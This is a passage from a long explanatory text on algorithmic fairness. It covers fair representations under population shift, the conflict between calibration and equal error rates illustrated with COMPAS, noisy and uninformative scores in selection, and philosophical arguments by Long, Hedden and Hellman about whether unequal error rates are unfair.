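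To pursue both goals, Zhao and colleagues trained two adversaries, one for each outcome, and gave mistakes about the two outcomes equal total weight, however rare one of them was. They tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, where Y is whether a defendant reoffended within two years. The base rates are 40% for white defendants and 53% for Black defendants. On this dataset, their method gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than the other methods for learning representations, although all of them lost some accuracy.

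The method did less well on the census data. Only a quarter of the people have high incomes, so equal weighting makes each high earner count about three times as much as each low earner. The method was the only one to nearly equalize the error rates of men and women, but it made many more errors in total. In Zhao and Gordon's network without an adversary, the error rate was about 19.5% for men and 8% for women. If the rates became equal and their sum did not fall, each would be at least about 14%, so predictions for women would be considerably worse.

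Conditioning on the outcome avoids the problem described by the theorem about base rates, but it gives up the goal of equal selection rates. Someone may still want equal selection rates, perhaps because past discrimination caused the difference in base rates. The encoder also needs Y for its training data, which ties it to that outcome.

### When the recorded outcomes are biased

Errors in Zhao and Gordon's theorem are measured against recorded outcomes, which may themselves be wrong. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 people in each group are truly qualified, but assessors wrongly recorded 100 unqualified members of A as qualified and 100 qualified members of B as unqualified. The records would then show base rates of 60% and 40%. A bank that approved the 1,000 truly qualified people would make no mistakes and satisfy demographic parity, but measured against the records it would make 200 errors,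 the minimum in the theorem. A bank that followed the records perfectly would appear to make no errors and to satisfy equalized odds, although it would have repeated all the assessors' mistakes.

So a drop in measured accuracy is not always a real loss. Jones and colleagues point out that when researchers build a benchmark by randomly splitting one biased dataset into training and test data, the test data contain the same bias, so the model with the highest measured accuracy is likely to reproduce it.

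But even with equal selection rates, the bank still has to learn which 500 people in B to approve from records that label some of the best candidates as unqualified. Jones and colleagues tested such a case by corrupting one group's training labels while leaving the test labels unchanged, and found that hiding the group gave little benefit. So when records are biased, the objection that parity reduces accuracy is weaker, but hiding the group still may not lead the bank to approve the right people.

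### A changed population

Whether Z is independent of S depends on who applies as well as on the encoder. Suppose half of each group has a high code in the training data, and the bank approves everyone with a high code. It then opens a branch in another city, where 50% of applicants from A have a high code but only 30% of those from B do. If the bank uses the same encoder and rule there, its approval rates for the two groups will differ by 20 percentage points.

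Lechner and colleagues prove that a representation can guarantee demographic parity for every possible population only if it gives everyone the same code, which makes it useless for classification. If people get different codes, a rule based on those codes can approve some people and reject others. Any such rule must approve at least one person in one group and reject at least one person in the other. At a branch where half of the applicants are exactly like the first person and half are exactly like the second, the rule would approve all of one group and none of the other.

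If the codes in group A shift by a total variation distance of a, and those in group B by b, the gap in selection rates can grow by at most a + b. In the imaginary new branch, a is 0 and b is 0.2, so the gap of 20 points is the largest these shifts allow. The codes cannot shift by more than the features they come from, so an owner who has good evidence that new applicants resemble the old ones still has a useful guarantee.

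Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dataset of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. This example is misleading because demographic parity compares the groups' selection rates, so changing the groups' sizes does not by itself affect it. The problem arises when the kinds of people who apply from each group differ from those in the dataset. Small numbers of applicants can also produce a substantial gap by chance. With 80 and 37 applicants, each with a 50% chance of a high code, the gap in selection rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

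Equalized odds is just as fragile. Lechner and colleagues show that for almost any rule that is neither always right nor always wrong, there is a population in which the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates average at least 50 percentage points. This holds even if nobody's true outcome changes. The same caution therefore applies to representations that match the groups within each outcome.

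Designers can avoid the problem if they have data from the population where vendors will use the representation. Lechner and colleagues acknowledge this and say that most papers with positive results assume such data. For demographic parity, the owner needs only the features and group membership of the new applicants, so it can retrain the encoder before anyone knows who will repay. For equalized odds, it also needs outcomes, which may take years to observe for loans. An easier precaution is to count how often each code occurs in each group at a new branch, which would immediately reveal the difference between 50% and 30%.

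The owner cannot promise that one encoder will make every later classifier fair, although Zemel and colleagues had hoped for this in 2013. Lechner and colleagues give the example of university admissions. Applicants differ by university, programme and year, so each combination may need its own check.

### A second task and three kinds of user

If the population stays the same, a second prediction task does not threaten demographic parity, because demographic parity does not depend on the outcome being predicted, whereas equalized odds does. Suppose the bank wants to predict who will repay a loan, and also which customers will stay for five years so that it can offer them a discount.

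| Group | Repays and stays | Repays and leaves | Defaults and stays | Defaults and leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 150 | 100 | 300 |
| B | 300 | 100 | 150 | 450 |

Suppose Z contains the correct answer to both questions for every customer. Then no classifier on Z can violate equalized odds for loans, because in both groups 75% of those who repay and 25% of those who default will stay. Even a vendor who gave loans to the customers who will stay would have the same error rates in both groups.

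With discounts, however, the two groups would fare differently. A vendor who gave discounts to the customers who will repay would reach 450 of the 550 loyal customers in A (82%) but only 300 of the 450 in B (67%). The vendor would also give discounts to 33% of the disloyal customers in A and 18% of those in B.

Theorem 1 of Lechner and colleagues generalizes this. If two different tasks involve the same population and the groups' base rates differ for at least one task, no representation can allow perfect decisions on both tasks and also prevent every violation of equalized odds on both. If Z allows perfect decisions on both, a vendor can always use the answer for one task to decide the other. This would satisfy equalized odds in both directions only if the four types of customer in the table occurred in the same proportions in each group, but then the groups' base rates would be equal for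 both tasks.

As stated, the theorem needs an exception for outcomes that are exact opposites, such as repaying and defaulting. A representation that shows only whether a person will repay is enough to predict both outcomes perfectly, and any classifier that uses only that representation satisfies equalized odds for both.

How serious the theorem is depends on who uses Z. Lechner and colleagues add a third type to Madras and colleagues' adversarial and indifferent vendors, and define what each one requires of a representation:

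- For a malicious user, who wants to discriminate, every classifier on Z must be fair.
- For an accuracy-driven user, who ignores fairness, every classifier with the lowest possible error must be fair.
- For a fairness-driven user, who looks for a rule that is both fair and accurate, at least one such rule must exist.

Theorem 1 is about malicious users. An accuracy-driven bank would use each answer for the task it belongs to, make no mistakes and satisfy equalized odds on both tasks. A fairness-driven bank could do the same. But this depends on perfect information. With an imperfect Z, the most accurate classifier can have very different error rates in the two groups, as with the code in the first section that predicted repayment better in A than in B. Lechner and colleagues also note that a user who has only a sample of labelled data may not find the most accurate classifier, so a guarantee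 about that classifier may not cover the one in use.

For some measures of fairness, no encoder can stop a malicious user from violating them. Predictive rate parity, a relative of calibration, requires that the people a bank approves are equally likely to be qualified in both groups. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other are qualified, a bank can violate this by ignoring Z and approving everyone.

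### What happens when a model moves between hospitals

Hospitals in several countries have published similar medical images, so researchers can test models on real changes of population. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on chest radiographs from Boston. Each model was trained to detect one of three conditions or to predict that a radiograph showed no disease. Some models were trained in the ordinary way, and others with one of five methods meant to make models fairer or more robust, including two that train against an adversary. The researchers then tested the models on radiographs from Stanford, Bethesda, Alicante and Hanoi.

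The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between groups in the share of ill patients whom a model missed. In the Boston data, ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For an enlarged heart, the gap between patients over 80 and those under 40 was about 20 points. Several of the fairness methods nearly closed such gaps while keeping a similar AUC.

Models with small gaps in Boston did not reliably have small gaps elsewhere. Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' gaps in Boston and their gaps on the other data for 16 combinations of task and protected attribute. The correlation was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs with age as the attribute, so the fairest models in Boston were generally also the fairest elsewhere. It was −0.50 for detecting a collapsed lung with the combination of sex and race as the attribute. The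 correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and weakly positive in three more.

An ordinary model that moved the other way, from Stanford to Boston, shows how a gap can appear. The model predicted the absence of disease, and at Stanford it wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. The two populations were very different, since 10% of the Stanford images and 40% of the Boston images showed no disease.

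Hiding demographic information helped more on outside data than these results might suggest. Yang and colleagues asked which model a hospital should choose if it has only its own data. Among models with a satisfactory AUC, they compared selection rules across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. On average, choosing the model whose internal codes revealed the least about the protected attribute led to smaller gaps on the outside data than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the hospital's own data. The training method with the smallest average gaps used an adversary that predicted the group without conditioning on the disease.

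This is the best evidence here that hiding group membership can still work when the population changes, but it concerns averages, and gaps remained. The probes were also linear, so the best models may still have contained nonlinear traces of the group.

Jones and colleagues obtained less favourable results for accuracy. They introduced a known bias into one group's training data by removing some images, altering images, or corrupting labels, then tested the models on unaltered data. Hiding group membership improved accuracy for the affected group only when they had altered its images and group membership was easy to predict from the images. When group membership was hard to predict, hiding it substantially lowered accuracy for both groups. They suggest that in such cases the features that reveal the group are more entangled with those that reveal the disease, so an encoder cannot remove one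 without damaging the other.

The two studies do not contradict each other. Yang and colleagues measured gaps between groups, which can shrink while accuracy falls, and they excluded models with a poor AUC. They also used real changes of population, whereas Jones and colleagues created theirs because a real test would need both a biased dataset and an unbiased one. Jones and colleagues note that anyone with an unbiased dataset could train on it instead.

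Yang and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor a model's performance in each group for as long as they use it, because a model that its developer found fair in testing may not be fair elsewhere. They also caution against hiding an attribute that is a cause of the disease, as sex is for breast cancer.

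## How a neutral scoring rule can select unqualified members of one group more often

A bank may approve unqualified people more often in one group because it must satisfy demographic parity, or because someone deliberately chose them. The same gap can appear when the bank scores everyone the same way, applies one cut-off to all and ignores group membership. This can happen because the groups have different base rates, because the score is less informative about one group, or because it contains more random error for one group.

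### A calibrated score and unequal base rates

Suppose 900 people apply from each group, and 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B are qualified. Everyone scores either 0.8 or 0.2. The scores are calibrated, so in both groups 80% of the people who score 0.8 are qualified, and 20% of those who score 0.2 are qualified. The bank approves everyone who scores 0.8.

| Group | Score | Decision | Qualified | Unqualified |
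|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | approve | 480 | 120 |
| A | 0.2 | reject | 60 | 240 |
| B | 0.8 | approve | 240 | 60 |
| B | 0.2 | reject | 120 | 480 |

The bank approves 120 of the 360 unqualified people in A (33.3%) and 60 of the 540 in B (11.1%). Group A has twice as many high scorers, so it has twice as many mistaken approvals. It also has fewer unqualified people, which further raises the share of them who are approved.

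A formula connects these numbers. Let π be a group's base rate, t its true positive rate, f its false positive rate and p its precision, the share of approved people who are qualified. Approved qualified people make up πt of the group, and approved unqualified people make up (1 − π)f. The ratio of unqualified to qualified people among the approved is therefore

(1 − π)f / πt = (1 − p)/p,

which rearranges to

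f = π/(1 − π) × (1 − p)/p × t.

Here the precision is 0.8 in both groups, and the true positive rates are 88.9% in A and 66.7% in B. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.889 = 0.333 for A and 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.667 = 0.111 for B.

Chouldechova (2017) used this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to show that equal precision conflicts with equalized odds. If two groups have the same p and the same t but different base rates, the first factor makes their false positive rates differ, unless the rule approves no unqualified people or no qualified people.

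Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about the scores themselves, so it does not depend on where the bank puts its cut-off. A calibrated score has an average equal to the group's base rate. Suppose that qualified people average g₁ in both groups and unqualified people average g₀ in both. Then

πg₁ + (1 − π)g₀ = π, or g₀ = π(1 − g₁ + g₀),

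must hold for two different values of π. That is possible only if g₀ = 0 and g₁ = 1, which means the score predicts every outcome perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues add that near misses don't help much, since satisfying the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

### When a positive prediction is a burden

In lending, a false positive gives an unqualified person a loan they want, but in settings where a positive is something people want to avoid, the group with more false positives is worse off.

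*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives a harmless example in which the organizers of a caving trip have to exclude anyone over six feet tall but know only the length of each person's stride. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall, and the organizers exclude everyone with a stride of 160 or more. In the paper's illustrative figures, they wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women who would have fitted (20%) and 40 of the 80 men who would have fitted (50%). The rule uses no information about sex except what stride contains. The organizers exclude a higher share of the men who would have fitted because more men have long strides and fewer men are short enough.

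COMPAS is a commercial tool with the same structure and much higher stakes. Courts in parts of the United States use it to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 10, how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It does not use race as an input. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests, counting scores of 5 or more as higher risk.

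| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Rated lower risk, among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica called the tool biased against black defendants. Northpointe, its maker, replied that defendants with the same score had roughly the same chance of a new arrest, whatever their race. The figures support both descriptions. Among those rated higher risk, about 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest.

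The formula splits the gap into three factors. The odds of a new arrest, π/(1 − π), were about 1.6 times as high for black defendants, and their true positive rate was about 1.4 times as high. Their slightly higher precision contributed a factor of about 0.85. Multiplying 1.6 × 1.4 × 0.85 gives 1.9, the ratio of 44.9% to 23.5%. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* describes the differences in error rates as a direct consequence of using an instrument without predictive bias on groups that reoffend at different rates. But the formula is an identity, so it would hold even if the difference in arrests came from biased policing, and it cannot show whether the base rates are right.

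*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building this dataset had raised the overall two-year rate of new arrests to 45.1%, instead of the correct 36.2%. The base rates and precision above are therefore probably too high. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica pointed out that the tool had put 59% of black defendants in the higher-risk category.

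### A score that says less about one group

Unqualified people in one group can be selected more often than those in the other even if both groups have the same base rate and exactly the same scores. In the next example, each group has 1,000 people, of whom half are qualified and half score high.

| Group | Score | Decision | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | approve | 450 | 50 |
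| A | low | reject | 50 | 450 |
| B | high | approve | 250 | 250 |
| B | low | reject | 250 | 250 |

If the score is the representation Z, it hides group membership completely, and the bank selects 50% of each group. Yet the bank approves 10% of unqualified people in A and 50% in B. It also rejects 10% of qualified people in A and 50% in B, where the score predicts qualification no better than a coin toss.

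As with the code in the first section, approving the high scorers is still the most accurate rule for a bank that sees only Z.

This score is not calibrated, because a high score means a 90% chance of being qualified in A and a 50% chance in B. If every score were equally common in both groups and implied the same chance of being qualified in both, then every combination of score and outcome would be equally common in both, and the error rates would match. So whenever a representation hides the group completely and a classifier that uses it still has unequal error rates, at least one code must imply a different chance of being qualified in each group. A data owner who knows outcomes can check for this by comparing the share of qualified people behind each code in the two groups.

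*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020), a law review article, gives an everyday example. A professor sets an exam that is three quarters multiple choice, a format that measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's. Suppose the extra errors mostly give unprepared men good grades. Men as a group then seem to benefit, but a well-prepared man loses the chance to distinguish himself from the unprepared men. A well-prepared woman loses that chance too if nobody can tell whose exam is whose. In Hellman's view, unequal accuracy alone does not show whether the exam is unfair to men, because that also depends on whether the errors raise or lower their grades.

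### A score with more random error for one group

A raw test score or an interviewer's rating is a measurement, and measurements can be less precise for some people than for others. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, model this with the equation

estimate = true quality + σ × random error,

where the random error follows a standard normal distribution and σ depends on the group. They mention two sources of such a difference. People in one group may vary more in how they perform on a test, or the person judging them may have less experience with that group. In France, for instance, only one of the 40 largest listed companies had a female chief executive between 2016 and 2020, so recruiters had little practice in judging women for such posts.

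Suppose an employer hires everyone whose estimate is above 2, and the standard deviation of the errors, σ, is 0.5 in one group and 1.5 in the other. A candidate with a true quality of 0 is hired only if the error exceeds 2. That is four standard deviations in the precisely measured group, where it happens 0.003% of the time, but only 1.33 in the noisily measured group, where it happens 9.1% of the time.

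Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution in both groups, and candidates are qualified if their true quality is above 2. The employer then hires 2% of unqualified people in the precise group and 12% in the noisy one. But it hires a smaller share of qualified people in the noisy group, 59% compared with 73% in the precise group.

An employer who knew the size of the noise would give less weight to the noisy estimates. The best guess of a candidate's quality is the estimate multiplied by 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.8 for the precise group and 0.31 for the noisy one. For an estimate of 2, the best guess is therefore 1.6 in the precise group and about 0.6 in the noisy one. The table compares three ways of hiring the same total number of people from groups of equal size.

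| Rule | Hired, precise group | Hired, noisy group | Average true quality of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off on the raw estimate | 3.7% | 13.4% | 1.12 |
| Equal selection rates | 8.5% | 8.5% | 1.33 |
| One cut-off on the discounted estimate | 13.4% | 3.7% | 1.39 |

Equal selection rates give better hires than the group-blind rule. Emelianov and colleagues prove that this always happens when true quality has the same normal distribution in both groups and the estimates are unbiased. The usual trade-off between equal rates and quality disappears because the group-blind rule was giving places to candidates whose estimates were too high by chance. Equal selection rates still leave unequal error rates. At a selection rate of 8.5%, the employer hires 93% of the qualified people in the group with precise estimates and only 47% in the group with noisy ones.

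Their extended paper, *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (2021), adds the discounting employer and finds that, when places are scarce, the group-blind rule selects too few candidates from the precise group, while discounting selects too few from the noisy group. Both effects reverse for an employer who takes more than half of all candidates. The choice of baseline matters for policy because a rule requiring equal selection rates would increase the average quality of one employer's hires and reduce the other's. Emelianov and colleagues expect discounting to be the more realistic description if the noisy group is a minority with which employers have little experience.

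The pattern also appears in other models of selection. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) lists 31 patterns that follow from a simple model of fallible judges, and one of them is that a raw-score cut-off over-admits a group whose scores are noisier.

### Why predictions shrink toward the group's average

Uncertainty has a different effect when the score is a prediction instead of a raw measurement. In *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (2021), the economist Claire Lazar Reich used data from a US Census Bureau survey to predict whether people would report being able to pay their rent, mortgage and utilities in 2016. Her predictions used only their assets, debts and monthly income two years earlier. About 93% of people who had studied beyond high school kept up their payments, compared with about 89% of those who had not.

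The predictions did not take education into account, but at every cut-off the more educated group had higher true positive and false positive rates. Among people who would fail to pay, the more educated were more likely to be classed as creditworthy than the less educated. The same was true among people who would pay.

Reich's explanation starts from the fact that a good prediction is cautious. When financial data leave much unknown, the best guess about an exceptional person stays close to the average for people with similar data. The data also differ between groups, since the lower-scoring group tends to have less income and fewer assets. So although the lender never sees the group, each group's scores gather around that group's own average. In Reich's model, the expected score of a person in group G with true ability a is

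γa + (1 − γ)μ_G,

where μ_G is the group's average ability and γ is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. With perfect information γ is 1 and the group average drops out. With less information, the average counts for more.

In one of her examples, the higher group has an average of 0, the lower group has an average of −1, and γ is 0.5 for both. Someone with an ability of 1 has an expected score of 0.5 if they are in the higher group and 0 if they are in the lower one. If people with an ability above 0 are creditworthy and a selective lender approves scores above 1, the model gives the first two rows below.

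| Group | Share of variation captured (γ) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher average | 0.5 | 29% | 2.5% |
| Lower average | 0.5 | 9% | 0.3% |
| Lower average, better data | 0.8 | 23% | 0.1% |

This is again the effect of unequal base rates, since the scores are calibrated and about 50% of one group and 24% of the other are creditworthy. The model also shows how this effect reaches individuals and why its direction differs from the hiring example. Noise makes raw estimates more extreme, so more people get over a high cut-off, while missing information makes predictions less extreme, so fewer do.

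### Better data or separate cut-offs

The last row of the table shows Reich's proposed remedy, which she calls affirmative information. The lender gathers more data about the lower-average group, so that the group's scores follow ability more closely, and keeps a single cut-off. In the example, the group's true positive rate rises from 9% to 23%, which helps its qualified members. But its false positive rate falls further below the other group's, so unqualified people's chances become less equal. Reich accepts this for lending, where she sees little reason to give people who will default an equal chance of a loan.

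She also proves that the lower group can match the higher group's true positive rate only if it makes up a larger share of approvals than of creditworthy people, or receives more accurate classifications. This is because the true positive rate equals precision multiplied by the ratio of the selection rate to the base rate. Affirmative action, in the sense of a lower cut-off for the lower group, uses the first option.

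Separate cut-offs can have large side effects. Among the 1,800 applicants with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the bank would have to approve a random two thirds of B's low scorers, as well as its high scorers, to give qualified people in B the same 88.9% chance of approval as in A. To equalize both error rates, it could reject 2 in 11 of A's high scorers and approve 2 in 11 of B's low scorers.

| Rule | A: true and false positive rates | B: true and false positive rates | Correct decisions |
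|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 89%, 33% | 67%, 11% | 80% |
| Also approve two thirds of B's low scorers | 89%, 33% | 89%, 70% | 67% |
| Equalize both rates | 73%, 27% | 73%, 27% | 73% |

Under the second rule, unqualified people in B are twice as likely to get a loan as those in A, which reverses the original gap. The third rule removes both gaps, but the bank then rejects people from A with an 80% chance of repaying while accepting people from B with a 20% chance. Finely graded scores would make the adjustments less crude, because the bank could start with people close to the cut-off.

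Reich compared the two remedies on the survey data. To test affirmative information, she retrained the model that scored the less educated group, using a much richer set of answers, including ones on food security, family structure and use of social programmes. This reduced the average squared error of its predictions from 0.098 to 0.092. At every cut-off, borrowers repaid a larger share of loans under affirmative information than under affirmative action. But before lenders reacted, affirmative action helped creditworthy people in the less educated group more.

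That changed when she let the lender choose new cut-offs to maximize profit, assuming each default loses k times as much as a good loan earns. Under affirmative action, the lender became stricter with everybody, and the two groups' true positive rates met between their earlier levels. When k reached about 45, it stopped lending. Affirmative information left the more educated group's rate almost unchanged and, except at the lowest values of k, raised the less educated group's rate above its level under affirmative action.

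Reich acknowledges that the remedy has limits. Data cost money, and when a lender approves nearly everyone, better information pushes some people in the lower group below the cut-off. The study also simulated both the lender and its reaction. The approach requires the lender to know who belongs to the group and to collect sensitive details about them, which is nearly the opposite of hiding group membership.

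### Whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves

Long argues that they are not. In his view, a decision procedure is fair if its cut-off weighs the risks to everyone properly. If wrongly detaining someone is four times as bad as wrongly releasing someone, for example, a judge should detain only people with more than an 80% chance of a new arrest. If detention does more harm in one community than in another, the cut-offs may have to differ, whatever the base rates. Equalizing false positive rates, however, means adjusting cut-offs according to base rates and regardless of anyone's interests.

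He tests this with the example of a teacher who grades papers from two discussion sections. Some papers deserve an A and some a B. In each section, 80% of the papers that get a B deserve a B.

| | Papers that deserve an A | Papers that deserve a B | Bs given | Bs given wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Section 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 |

Among papers that deserved an A, 10% got a B in Section 1 and 40% in Section 2. Filbert, who wrote one of the four misgraded papers in Section 2, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. If the teacher had been slightly harsher in Section 1, giving 12 Bs of which 3 were wrong, Filbert should prefer Section 2, even though its false positive rate would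 still be higher (40% against 15%).

Long builds a general argument from this. A higher false positive rate in your group gives you no reason to prefer belonging to the other group, so you have no complaint of procedural unfairness based on that rate. If nobody in the group has such a complaint, the unequal rates do not make the procedure unfair.

The first step is the weak one, because it depends on what stays fixed when a person imagines changing groups. Filbert's paper stays the same. But a creditworthy applicant from a poorer group might have had a higher income, and so a higher score, if she had grown up in the richer group. In Reich's model, the person with an ability of 1 would expect a score of 0.5 in the other group instead of 0, which looks like a reason to prefer that group. Long could answer that her complaint is about the unequal incomes and not about the lender's procedure,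 which treats everyone with her finances alike. The disagreement is then about whether a lender is responsible for inequalities reflected in its data.

Long's second argument is harder to answer. Suppose a city used COMPAS scores to decide who gets a cash grant meant for people at high risk of a new arrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher cut-off for black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk got the grant. A principle of fairness should not require this, but requiring equal false positive rates leads to it for the same reason that it leads to leniency toward black defendants in detention decisions.

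He also suggests why the principle seems attractive. Suppose the organizers of the caving trip knew everyone's height and had 120 places for the 50 men and 100 women who would fit. It would be fair to give each of them the same one-in-five chance of exclusion, and excluding men and women at different rates would clearly be discrimination. The organizers of the original trip can't run such a lottery because they don't know who would fit.

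Long holds that calibration is necessary for fairness once the cut-offs are right, because a miscalibrated score amounts to a different cut-off for each group. False positive rates alone cannot distinguish the three causes, but only the calibrated score with unequal base rates meets Long's standard. The raw estimates with unequal noise fail because a cut-off of 2 corresponds to an expected quality of 1.6 in one group and only 0.6 in the other. The score that is less informative about group B also fails, because a low scorer in B is as likely to be qualified as a high scorer in B and far more likely than a low scorer in A.

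### The coin case

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, reaches a similar conclusion with equal base rates. In his example, each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coins will land heads. The obvious method is to use the label as the score and predict heads when it is above 0.5, regardless of the person's room. No other method can be expected to do as well.

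| Room | People | Label | Prediction | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.75 | heads | 9 | 3 |
| A | 8 | 0.125 | tails | 1 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 0.6 | heads | 6 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 0.4 | tails | 4 | 6 |

Half of the coins in each room land heads. But the false positive rate is 3 in 10 in room A and 4 in 10 in room B, the false negative rates are 1 in 10 and 4 in 10, and the selection rates are 60% and 50%. Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria of fairness, and this method violates every one except calibration. He concludes that none of the other ten can be a requirement of fairness, because the method is perfectly fair.

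The error rates differ because room A has mostly clear cases and room B has mostly close calls. Statisticians call the general problem infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone in a group, including people far from the cut-off, so it is a poor measure of how a rule treats people near the cut-off. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that reading gaps in error rates as faults in an algorithm's design, though natural, has deep statistical limitations.

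Hedden concedes that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not influence which coin anyone gets. "People are not coins", a reply that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has summarized, objects to the analogy. The objection does not affect his narrow conclusion, because one fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not always necessary for fairness. He also notes that the argument still holds if people's features come from an unjust process, provided that rooms are assigned at random. The argument leaves open whether unequal error rates are unfair when group membership itself influences those features, as in the case that prompted the debate. Hedden allows that a gap in error rates may be evidence of unfairness there.

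### Error rates as a warning sign

Hellman argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness mostly concerns what to do. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful award of damages. A legal system that convicted black defendants on the civil standard of proof and white defendants on the criminal one would discriminate.

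Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups, because the rates of the two errors should reflect how a society weighs them against each other. For COMPAS, this ratio is about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as if wrongly rating someone dangerous counts as a minor error when the defendant is black and a serious one when the defendant is white.

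Hellman accepts that this appearance can mislead. A fair court would produce a very different ratio if the police arrested 100 people at random than if they arrested only strong suspects. In the example with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio is 3 in group A and 1/3 in group B, although the bank applies one standard to everyone. The measure can also miss a problem. When the score was less informative about group B, both error rates were 10% in A and 50% in B, so the ratio was 1 in both groups.

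She therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason for suspicion, not as proof. Unequal ratios make it more important to check the data, because a wrong base rate does more damage when it leads to such different errors. COMPAS relies on arrests, which reflect where police look as well as who commits crimes. Long agrees that if judges read the scores as the chance of a new crime, and police are more likely to arrest black people who offend, then the scores are miscalibrated for the judges' purpose.

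The two sides disagree about base rates that are accurate but result from earlier injustice. Hellman's example is a tool that uses low educational attainment to predict new offences. If black defendants left school early because their schools were worse, the tool uses the effects of an earlier wrong as a reason to wrong them again. She calls this compounding injustice and thinks decision makers have a duty to avoid it. Long and Hedden can agree that something is wrong, but would locate it in the schools or in the use of the prediction. In practice, Hellman's preferred remedy resembles Reich's. She wants more accurate predictions and would let an algorithm use race to decide which other features to rely on. Unstable housing, for instance, may predict new offences better for white defendants than for black ones.

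Later writers have questioned whether fairness requires calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that there is no obvious reason to treat algorithms differently. If he is right, then calibration, the only criterion the coin case did not rule out, is not a requirement of fairness either. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition called spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies it, but unlike calibration, it is compatible with equalized odds even when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Accepting spanning in place of calibration therefore removes the mathematical conflict, but a score that satisfies only spanning may mean different things in different groups.

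Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that such criteria are the right subject, because an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people. Hedden takes a similar view on practical matters. He suggests that the best response to an unjust outcome may be to leave the predictions alone and change how people use them, for example by using different risk thresholds for bail, or to change the conditions that made the groups differ, through reparations, tax law or criminal justice reform.
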